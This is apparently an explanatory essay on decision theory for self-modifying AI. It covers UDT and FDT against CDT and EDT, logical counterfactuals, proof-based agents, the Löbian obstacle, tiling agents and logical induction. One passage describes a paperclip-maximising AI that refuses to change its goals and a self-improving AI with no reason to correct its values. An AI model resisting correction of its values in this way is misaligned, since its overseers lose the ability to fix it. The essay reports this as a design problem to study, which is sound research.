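In Dai's own, starker example, an AI has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a perfect predictor asks for the $100 and offers nothing in return. On tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves the AI with an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An agent that decides what is best after seeing heads will keep its money, but Dai's agent hands it over because it follows the best policy. The two methods usually agree, because a policy can respond to information, and the best policy is usually to take whichever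 action is best given that information.

An agent that selects policies but judges them by their causal effects will still pay in retro-blackmail, because it will reason that a policy adopted now cannot affect a prediction based on its original code. UDT's second idea is that the agent should treat its choice as determining the output of its algorithm whenever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm, as the researcher did. This requires an account of logical counterfactuals, that is, of what would be true if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

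An agent with both ideas refuses the retro-blackmailer. It also seems to have no reason to replace itself, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act. Functional decision theory (FDT) rests on the second idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have it choose among policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT to a leading philosophy journal.

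### Whether getting richer shows rationality

Many philosophers know these arguments and still take both boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis (1981) answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On his view, the box that might have held the million was already empty when they chose, so leaving the $1,000 would only have made them poorer.

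Defenders of CDT can also accept that it is wise to become a one-boxer in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they may hold that cultivating the disposition is rational while the act it produces is not. On this view, failing the test of reflective consistency is not a defect, because a theory of which acts are rational can be true even if a rational person would sometimes pay to stop following it. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this consequence, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who themselves think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

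Lewis's answer relies on a distinction that Wells draws in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better because it has better options, which is no evidence for CDT.

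Yudkowsky and Soares would call the dinner unfair, because the host rewards people for the theory they hold. Newcomb's predictor rewards people for whether they will take one box, however they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. But they admit they cannot define fairness exactly. Someone could copy an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. Only actions matter in this game, but the FDT agent always loses, while others may win.

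Schwarz tests the idea of fairness with another case, "Newcomb's Revenge", in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). A demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. The original predictor responds to the choice at hand, while the demon responds to a choice in another game, but it is hard to say why that should matter to an agent who might meet either. A commenter replied that people often extend trust to those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. That seems right about human life, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on the agent's surroundings.

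Other cases count against each theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and notes that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines a problem from Arif Ahmed in which the agent chooses boxes and also bets on whether the predictor was right. An agent that plans ahead using CDT ends up with a combination of choice and bet that pays $50 less than another combination, whatever the prediction was. This is awkward for two-boxers, who object to one-boxing because it leaves money behind whatever the prediction was.

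The ranking also depends on how one measures success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a theory by what would happen if someone imposed it on a whole population. Under certain assumptions, his own new theory scores best. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the debate over CDT. That conclusion looks correct for the question of which individual acts are rational.

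### The objections of Schwarz and MacAskill

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will keep a victim's ruinous secret for a single payment of $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. A commenter objected that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent will never be in this position. Schwarz replied that he meant a very reliable but fallible blackmailer. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but would rather judge a theory by its results in a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He acknowledges that he cannot prove his test is better.

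His "Procreation" case is meant to show that following FDT can make a person's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. An agent in his place who followed CDT would exist just as surely and be happier.

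Schwarz also proposes building an agent that resists blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. Pride would work against the retro-blackmailer too if the agent's makers put it into the original code. But if a criminal sends the same demand to everyone without predicting who will pay, the proud agent will still refuse and suffer the damage. An FDT agent will pay if the damage would be worse than the payment, because its refusal would not have prevented the demand.

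MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. She left a note explaining this. FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks that if an agent is certain of the result of every option, any acceptable theory must recommend the best one, and FDT breaks this rule.

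The researcher Abram Demski replied that one should judge the choice by the odds stated in the problem. An agent disposed to take Left dies once in 10²⁴ cases, while one disposed to take Right pays $100 every time. The first disposition is better for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. To Demski, the agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost an excellent bet and now calls it irrational. This explains why FDT recommends Left, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the odds stop mattering once the agent sees the bomb.

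MacAskill also points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Such a predictor would not be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would apparently recommend two-boxing, even though its appeal was supposed to be that it recommends one-boxing. Demski is willing to two-box against some predictors of this kind.

MacAskill's most relevant objection for building an AI is that FDT's defenders conflate the question of which act is right with the question of which procedure an agent should follow. In chess, checkmate defines winning, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill would apply CDT to everything, including characters and procedures. On this view, it may be right to defect in a given Prisoner's Dilemma and also right to be the kind of agent that cooperates. He adds that the best procedure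 to code into an AI will be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and will depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

This removes much of the disagreement for AI designers, because they have to choose a procedure. Lewis's defence of two-boxing gives no reason to build a two-boxer, and Schwarz and MacAskill both allow that a selfish agent following CDT may be the wrong thing to build. But they deny that one simple theory will be the right specification in every environment.

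### Stable mistakes

A bad decision procedure can approve of itself. Under "alphabetical decision theory", which Yudkowsky and Soares mention, an agent takes whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If offered a choice between "keep" and "replace", the agent would keep the procedure.

Less silly agents can be stable in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill. For the same reason, a machine that wants only to make paperclips will refuse to become one that wants anything else. Yudkowsky calls such a feature a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning that agents with different versions of it would each choose to keep their own. He counts an agent's initial probabilities as another, so an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might see no reason to give it up. He also thinks that son of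 CDT and UDT are both stable, in which case the test does not favor either.

Yudkowsky contrasts such features with ordinary incompetence. A self-improving AI that plays poker badly or misunderstands general relativity has reason to correct itself, because these failings hinder it in pursuing any goal. It has no such reason to correct its values, and he argues that the same may hold for its decision theory, so its makers would have to get both right themselves.

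Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that such features will not fix themselves, but suggested building a system that defers to what humans would endorse on reflection. Its makers will need methods for making it defer to them about values anyway, and could use the same methods for its decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein had considered a similar approach and warned that people would first have to trust the system to use its initial decision theory to work out which decision theory they would have wanted.

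## How the procedure judges actions it will not take

Suppose a robot that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. *Embedded Agency* uses this "five-and-ten problem" to show how odd it is for an agent that knows its own code to compare its options. The robot's program is deterministic, so it has exactly one output here. If that output is "ten", the robot has to work out what would happen if it took the $5 to check that its choice is right. But it is logically impossible for the same program to output "five" in the same situation.

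UDT needs an answer to such questions, and an account of logical counterfactuals would provide one. CDT and EDT need something similar, because the expected utility formula uses *P*(*o* if *a*) for every action, including those the agent will not take.

### Conditioning on something that will not happen

EDT's conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

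Once the robot has worked out that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The formula for the expected utility of taking the $5 then becomes 0/0, which is undefined rather than low.

One repair is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but the conditional probability of an outcome then depends on how the agent thinks an unlikely action might come about. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed, always has this uncertainty because its universal distribution gives every finite sequence of actions a nonzero probability.

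Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a cosmic ray, as does *Embedded Agency*. Suppose the delivery robot is almost certain to take the tunnel, which is worth 7. The bridge is open and would be worth 10, but the robot would take it only if a cosmic ray damaged its processor, and a damaged robot has a 95% chance of driving into the river and scoring 0. The robot's expected utility conditional on taking the bridge is therefore only 0.5. So it takes the tunnel, as it expected to, and never finds out that an undamaged robot would do better on the bridge. Taking the bridge is correlated with damage because damage would cause the robot to take the bridge, even though taking the bridge would not damage its processor.

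A designer could make the agent try every action occasionally, as Kim and Lee's AIQI does. The robot would then sometimes cross the bridge undamaged. According to *Embedded Agency*, this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore, and even then it gives wrong answers in some cases. For example, an AI might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so the guard would learn by exploring that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would never hire a guard that steals routinely.

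Another option is to write the missing probabilities into the specification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does this with a "conditional completion", which replaces certainty with a small chance of error and then shrinks that chance towards zero. Suppose an agent and its copy both cooperate in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and get 2 each. If errors always affect both players together, the copy defects whenever the agent does, however rare errors are. The agent would get 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate. If errors are independent, the copy would almost certainly still cooperate when the agent defects, and the agent would get 3.

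Neither player ever defects, so nothing that happens in the game can favour either completion. The framework therefore has someone outside the game supply a "dependency distribution", a set of probabilities for how the agents might be related. The agents' initial beliefs also matter in a repeated version. If they think it likely enough that they are identical, they defect for a while and then cooperate forever. Otherwise they always defect. When a randomly drawn policy has a 1/4 chance of always defecting against a defector, the threshold is a 20% initial probability that they are identical. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high initial probability, since a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents.

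### Finding the action among the transistors

Sjölander's exact definitions show how CDT avoids dividing by zero. His models are lists of equations, each of which sets one variable from its causes and some background factors. An agent is one setting of all the background factors, which determines what it will do. CDT requires cutting the arrows into the agent's act, which means replacing the equation for that act with one that sets it to a fixed alternative. The alternative doesn't contradict the model, because the equation it would have conflicted with has been removed.

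However, the model must contain a separate equation for the act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a robot contains many transistors and nothing labelled "the action". One can draw a boundary around some of them, but this becomes difficult if the agent spreads itself across several machines. Treating the action as a single item also discards details that may matter. For example, if some choices take so much computation that the processor overheats, a model that leaves out the transistors may miss the overheating, and it is not obvious how to add it back.

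Someone must also decide which causal arrows to draw. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the ranking of CDT and EDT depends on an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, imposing CDT on everyone beats imposing EDT only if it raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. CDT wins by $1,000 without the arrow, and EDT wins by $999,000 if the theory entirely determines the prediction. Sjölander includes the arrow because he thinks that is what the standard story means, but the story does not specify how strongly the theory affects the prediction.

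### Finding every copy of the algorithm

UDT could use a similar graph, with a node for the agent's algorithm instead of its physical act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, arrows would run from this node to both players' moves. Changing the algorithm's output would change both moves, so UDT would recommend cooperating.

Drawing those arrows requires recognising that the copy runs the same algorithm, even if it is written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output, though some cases may be easy.

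Near-copies are even harder to handle. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the match is above 75%, so the agent should cooperate. A method that detected only perfect copies would leave out the arrow to this opponent, treat the opponent's move as independent and recommend defecting. This opponent refers directly to the agent's algorithm, but other programs may only resemble that algorithm or rely on a rough model of what it will do. There is no accepted rule for how much the algorithm's output should affect these programs.

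### Replacing the graph with proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's second version of UDT treats the environment as a program, E(), instead of a graph. E() contains the agent and computes the outcome. The agent's program, A(), outputs a policy. The method looks for proofs about what E() outputs if A() outputs a given policy. Nobody has to mark where the agent or its copies are, because finding a proof requires identifying them. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to also describe how programs run.

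The procedure receives the code of both programs, a finite list of policies and a list of outcomes in order from best to worst. It works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the policies in turn. For each one, check whether Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if A() outputs this policy, then E() outputs this outcome".
3. As soon as there is a proof, return that policy and stop.
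4. If no policy has a proof, move to the next-best outcome and go through the policies again.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the policy that comes first alphabetically.

The procedure is a specification rather than a program, because checking that no proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imagined device that no ordinary program can replace.

In the retro-blackmail case, a researcher uses the AI's original code to predict whether it will pay $100 million to stop a virus. For simplicity, the AI cannot rewrite itself. The policies are Pay and Refuse, and the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with 0 and looks for a proof that Pay leads to it. If A() outputs Pay, the researcher's run of the same code does too, so the researcher releases the virus and the AI loses $100 million. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, so the procedure tries Refuse.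 If A() outputs Refuse, so does the researcher's run, and no virus appears. This proves that refusing leads to 0, so the procedure returns Refuse.

### When every promise has a proof

In ordinary logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. For example, "If 7 is even, the bridge is open" is true whether or not the bridge is open. This makes the procedure unreliable even in very simple cases.

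Suppose that E() outputs 3 for the policy High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and that A() is a one-line program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A() does not output Med. It therefore proves "if A() outputs Med, then E() outputs 3", along with every other statement that begins the same way. The procedure first looks for a proof that some policy leads to the outcome 3. If High comes first in the list of policies, it finds a proof and returns High, which is correct. If Med comes before High, it finds a proof for Med and returns Med.

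Every deterministic program has only one output in a given situation, so that alone doesn't show that a program that always outputs Low isn't choosing anything. The program might still be too simple to count as an agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as one, and it is hard to say how complicated a program must be before it makes sense to ask what it should have done.

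The procedure does avoid this mistake when it evaluates itself (when A() is the procedure). Suppose Med comes first in the list and Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure would not output Med. Then there would also be a proof that Med leads to 3. The procedure would find this proof and output Med, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the first proof cannot exist. (If High comes first, a proof that the procedure will not output Med may exist, but it does no harm, because the procedure has already returned High.) The blackmail case relies on the same reasoning, since a proof that paying leads to 0 would make the AI pay and lose 100.

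Self-reference does not protect every program that searches for proofs. *Embedded Agency* describes one for the five-and-ten problem that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and the $10 otherwise. If it found a proof of the statement in which *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the program gets $5, and the second because it does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, this implies that such a proof exists. With enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

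A false promise about Med would make Soares and Fallenstein's procedure choose Med, which would show that the promise was false. The other program avoids the $10 because of a false threat, so it never tests the threat. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure would take the $10, because there is a proof that this leads to the best outcome.

### Playing chicken

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post about work by Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, makes the protection a separate first step. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. The post calls this playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, the agent looks for a proof of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

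In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the game's code that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing leads to $42. Both statements about one-boxing can be true only if the agent does not one-box, so the system could prove that it does not. But the agent plays chicken, meaning that it takes any action the system proves it will not take. It would therefore one-box, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore proves a single payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved that for one class of simple agents in a predictable universe, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

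This blocks bad proofs without explaining what makes a counterfactual sensible. A commenter on the post suggested rejecting a conditional if its shortest proof includes a proof that the action never happens. The author replied that someone could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so such a test would depend on details of the proof search that nobody knew how to handle. The author also saw no good solution for problems without easy proofs of the payoffs, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs for the two players. Soares and Fallenstein's version has similar gaps in environments that involve chance or contain other agents searching for proofs about it.

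### The better predictor gets less

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which the procedure does badly for another reason. A human and an AI that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the AI is a very powerful predictor, concludes that it will adapt to whatever the human writes, and writes 9. The AI foresees this, and since any number above 1 would now earn it nothing, the best outcome it can prove is $1. It writes 1, and the human gets $9.

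Once the human has written 9, the AI's best possible reply is 1, so it is hard to point to a wrong step. But the human wrote 9 only because of what kind of program the AI runs. If the AI were known to write 5 whatever happened, the human's best choice would have been 5. The proofs don't capture this because the human relied on a general idea of how such programs behave, whereas the researcher in the blackmail case ran the AI's code. Graph-based UDT has the same difficulty with loose connections between algorithms, and searching for proofs does not remove it.

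### Whether there is a theory to find

Soares and Fallenstein think UDT needs a better understanding of logical counterfactuals. They expect some help from research on logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. They also allow that a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals may not exist.

The best reason to keep looking is that people manage to take the $10. *Embedded Agency* imagines asking someone who is sure to take it what would happen if they took the $5. The answer may be absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but the person still sees that the $5 is worse. Their method evidently works, though it may not involve logical counterfactuals, since people don't have the access to their own brains that a program can have to its code.

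In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's own action, so acting changes what the agent believes about the world. Wyeth and Hutter mention in passing a variant in which a hypothesis gains weight only by correctly predicting percepts, though each hypothesis can still treat the action as evidence. They describe this as giving weight to both CDT and EDT while judging the two by CDT's standards. They do not work out how such an agent would behave.

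The researcher Jessica Taylor, in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues that any such theory faces a basic obstacle, because reasoning about a world where a known program gives an output it does not give eventually leads to a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, the philosopher W. V. Quine similarly thought that certain examples cast doubt on the whole idea of analysing ordinary counterfactuals systematically.

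Taylor considers two replacements. The first is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent that is still deciding is uncertain what it will do, and it can use this uncertainty to consider what follows from each action, as proof-based UDT does. But once someone knows the output, every "if" statement about the other actions becomes trivially true, so one agent cannot easily judge whether another chose well. This is a serious problem for transparent design, because the designers are outsiders who know the code.

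Taylor prefers the second, on which an agent that had acted differently would have had different code. Suppose a robot reads its code, finds that it is program A, and turns left. If it had turned right, it would have been running another program, B, and would have read B instead. This involves no contradiction, but it means that the robot's makers would have written B, and that something earlier would have led them to.

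Abram Demski objected in the comments that such a world might be very unlike ours. Suppose turning left has always paid $10 and turning right would pay $5. The most likely worlds in which the robot still turns right might be ones where doing so pays $100. The robot would then turn right expecting $100 and get only $5. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a pure money-maximiser turning right for $5. Demski came to find the idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail. His objection resembles the cosmic-ray case, since both involve confusing the conditions that would lead to an action with the action's consequences.

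Researchers who study an agent from outside need less. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), researchers trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones. When an agent took a red pill with the left gate open, they could infer with 99.6% probability that it was the one trained to collect red pills, and so estimate what it would have done had the right gate been open. They note that this method depends on prior knowledge of a population of similar agents. It also estimates what the agent would do in another situation, rather than what would follow from another action in the same situation.

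Designers may also be able to avoid impossible worlds by comparing programs. A program that takes the $5 and a program that takes the $10 can both exist, so designers can ask which would earn more if installed in the robot. *clarifying logical counterfactuals* proposes a related method, which erases information, such as the fact that the agent maximises utility, from a problem's description until more than one action is consistent with it. Somebody has to decide what to erase, just as somebody has to supply the dependency distribution in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Once those choices are made, a procedure can be fully specified, but whether it picks the best action depends on them, much as AIXI's choices depend on its reference machine.

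Comparing programs also requires first separating the agent from the rest of the world. The inventor of a puzzle can do this easily, but an AI that rewrites itself has to compare its possible successors while it is part of that world.

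## Whether the agent can trust its own proofs

An AI that compares its possible successors has to judge how well they will reason in situations it has not foreseen. Suppose the delivery robot acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Handing over to a faster robot that follows the same rule is also an action, so the old robot must first prove that the handover is safe.

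The old robot could work out everything the new one will ever do and prove each action safe, but then it would have done all the new robot's thinking and have no reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in a 2013 paper and therefore required a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the builder cannot predict. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They used "tiling" for an agent's approval of successors built on the same principles as itself, repeated in each generation like tiles across a floor.

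Without a list of the new robot's actions, the old robot needs a general argument:

1. The new robot will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the new robot's system proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the new robot takes will be safe.

The first premise follows from the new robot's code. But if both robots use the same axioms, the second premise requires the old robot to prove that whatever its own system proves is true. The old robot can check any particular proof line by line and accept the conclusion, but that isn't enough. As a commenter explains in the LessWrong thread *AI reflection problem*, it has to know in advance that this would work for every proof its successor might find.

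### Löb's theorem

The notation □P means "this system has a proof of P". The robot needs the principle □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P") for every statement P. Anyone who relies on a set of axioms presumably believes this about them. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system proves □P → P for some statement P, it also proves P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that a proof system can therefore trust its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

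The proof relies on three facts about any system with enough arithmetic. If the system proves a statement, it also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. The system can prove that first fact about itself. It can also prove that proofs combine, so that proofs of X and of "if X, then Y" give a proof of Y. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves □P → P.
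2. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that amounts to "if this system proves L, then P".
3. If there were a proof of L, there would be a proof of □L → P, because that is what L amounts to. There would also be a proof of □L. Together these would give a proof of P. All this reasoning can take place inside the system, so the system proves □L → □P.
4. Combining this with step 1, the system proves □L → P.
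5. That is what L amounts to, so the system proves L.
6. Since there is now a proof of L, the system also proves □L.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give P.

A system that adopted the principle for every statement P would have to adopt it for "0 = 1". It would then prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system can do so. Now suppose P is "fording the river is safe". If the old robot could prove that P is true whenever its successor proves P, it could already prove P itself. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* point out that the robot wanted to delegate the work of proving that fording is safe. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

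The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacement logics with weaker assumptions.

The old robot can conclude only that, if its own axioms are consistent, a new robot relying on the same axioms will act safely, and it cannot prove that they are consistent. It already relies on these axioms whenever it acts, so one might argue that handing over to the new robot adds no risk. Wei Dai suggested something like this in the 2004 mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, where he proposed that the first AI need only prove that the second proves the same statements. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* objected that this shows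 the new robot's proofs to be as good as the old one's, but not that its actions will be safe. The old robot's designers could add an exemption for such successors, but the robot would then approve them because of the exemption, without having shown them to be safe.

Too much self-trust is also dangerous for an agent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a "procrastination paradox" in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose a robot has to press a button eventually, and any day will do. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's robot, which will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed. If today's robot trusts that proof, waiting is as good as pressing, so it waits. Each later robot reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

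### A chain of weaker systems

No consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about a weaker one. Let level 0 be Peano arithmetic. Level 1 adds the assumption that whatever level 0 proves is true. Levels 2 and 3 each add the same assumption about the level below.

A robot that uses level 3 can approve a successor that uses level 2. That robot can approve one that uses level 1, which can approve one that uses level 0. The last robot makes no assumption about the truth of anyone's proofs, so it cannot approve another robot that uses Peano arithmetic, and the chain ends after three handovers. Each robot can also prove less than the one before. For instance, the level 3 robot can prove that level 2 is consistent, but its successor cannot.

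A chain with a million levels would last for a million handovers, far fewer than the billion self-modifications Yudkowsky wanted a design to survive. Starting with a system that trusts every numbered level would not help either, because the first successor has to use one of those levels, and its number is finite. The loss is also odd, since nothing has happened to make the old robot think its reasoning deserves less trust.

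Another simple escape is to trust only short proofs. For any fixed length, say a million symbols, Peano arithmetic can prove that every proof up to that length has a true conclusion. In principle, this can be done by checking every text up to that length, but no computer could finish the task. A successor confined to short proofs might also miss the insights that made it worth building.

### Trust that does not run out

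Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two constructions that avoid the descent. In both, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of mathematical strength.

Benja Fallenstein's device for doing this leaves the number of remaining levels open. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol K, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a restricted principle of trust. Under this principle, if the system proves a statement about K, and K is more than 0, then the statement is true of K − 1. If the new robot acts only when it has proved that everything will be safe for the next K steps, the old robot can conclude that everything will be safe for K − 1 steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, which makes K steps in all, so the old robot can approve the handover by the same standard the new robot will use. Every later robot can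 use this system too.

Löb's theorem causes no contradiction here because the system proves only that its theorems are trustworthy if K is greater than 0, and it cannot prove that K is greater than 0. Its theorems are true for every value of K. This follows by induction, since the new principle holds trivially at K = 0, and if the theorems are true for one value of K, the principle holds for the next. People who study the robots can therefore see that they will be safe for any number of steps, but the robots themselves can guarantee safety only for K steps.

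The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), called the paper's constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". He proposed a different logic, and suggested letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent could then judge each of the second's conclusions individually, without vouching for all of them in advance. This could mean that a self-modifying machine must leave some parts of its code unchanged. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposed a similar design, in which a fixed program searches for proofs that a new controller would do better than the current one. The fixed program never has to approve its own replacement, but the commenter admitted that a controller that acts in the world might destroy the hardware the program runs on.

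Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described their solution as partial. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky listed the harder problems that arise for agents with uncertain beliefs and limited computing time. A valid proof remains valid whatever else an agent learns, so an agent that has proved an action good can stop thinking and act. An agent that compares expected utilities has no such stopping point, because a few more minutes of thought might reverse its ranking of two actions. The paper extended its method to uncertain environments only crudely, and did not settle what criterion a self-modifying agent of this kind should use to make decisions.

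### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz looked for an agent that could have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky explained their result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

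Suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence 20%, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it 100%. If it gives the sentence 30% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0%. No answer is stable. Christiano and colleagues instead required that

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

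where φ is any statement and the inner *P* is the agent's own symbol for its probabilities. The agent can then know its probabilities as precisely as one likes, but not exactly. It gives the sentence 30%. It is certain that this number lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and 30% confident that it is a hair below 30%.

They used a fixed-point theorem to show that such probabilities exist, but the theorem gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had worked out whether the result would let an agent approve its successors. Commenters then found that the result does not settle which action an agent should take. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, the principle constrains too little what it believes would happen if it did, so it may take the $5.

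*Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises the possibility of a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments. Such a program might change its estimate when it learns that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but nobody knows enough about how such a program would work to be sure.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it calculates further. They define when these probabilities are reasonable by treating them as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 60% means the agent offers to buy or sell shares at 60 cents. The shares are traded by programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the agent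 if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a certain program always outputs 0, but the agent keeps giving a 50% probability to each new statement that its next output will be 0. A trader can buy a share for 50 cents, collect $1 once the output is known, and repeat. It never risks more than 50 cents at a time, and its winnings have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise its probabilities, even if it has found no proof that the program always outputs 0.

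The same reasoning leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor could foresee that it would price a statement at 90 cents next week, but sold shares in it today at 60. A trader could buy now and sell later for 30 cents' profit, and do the same whenever such a gap appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

where *P*ₙ is the inductor's probability on day *n* and *m* is a later day. If it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it already gives φ a probability of at least about *p*. It doesn't need to know what calculation will change its mind.

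This is close to what the robot wanted, but with confidence instead of proof. The guarantee concerns the long run. The error shrinks towards zero as the days pass, but Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithms are also extraordinarily slow. Self-trust also covers only beliefs, so a robot that trusts what its successor will believe still needs a reason to think that its successor will act well on those beliefs.

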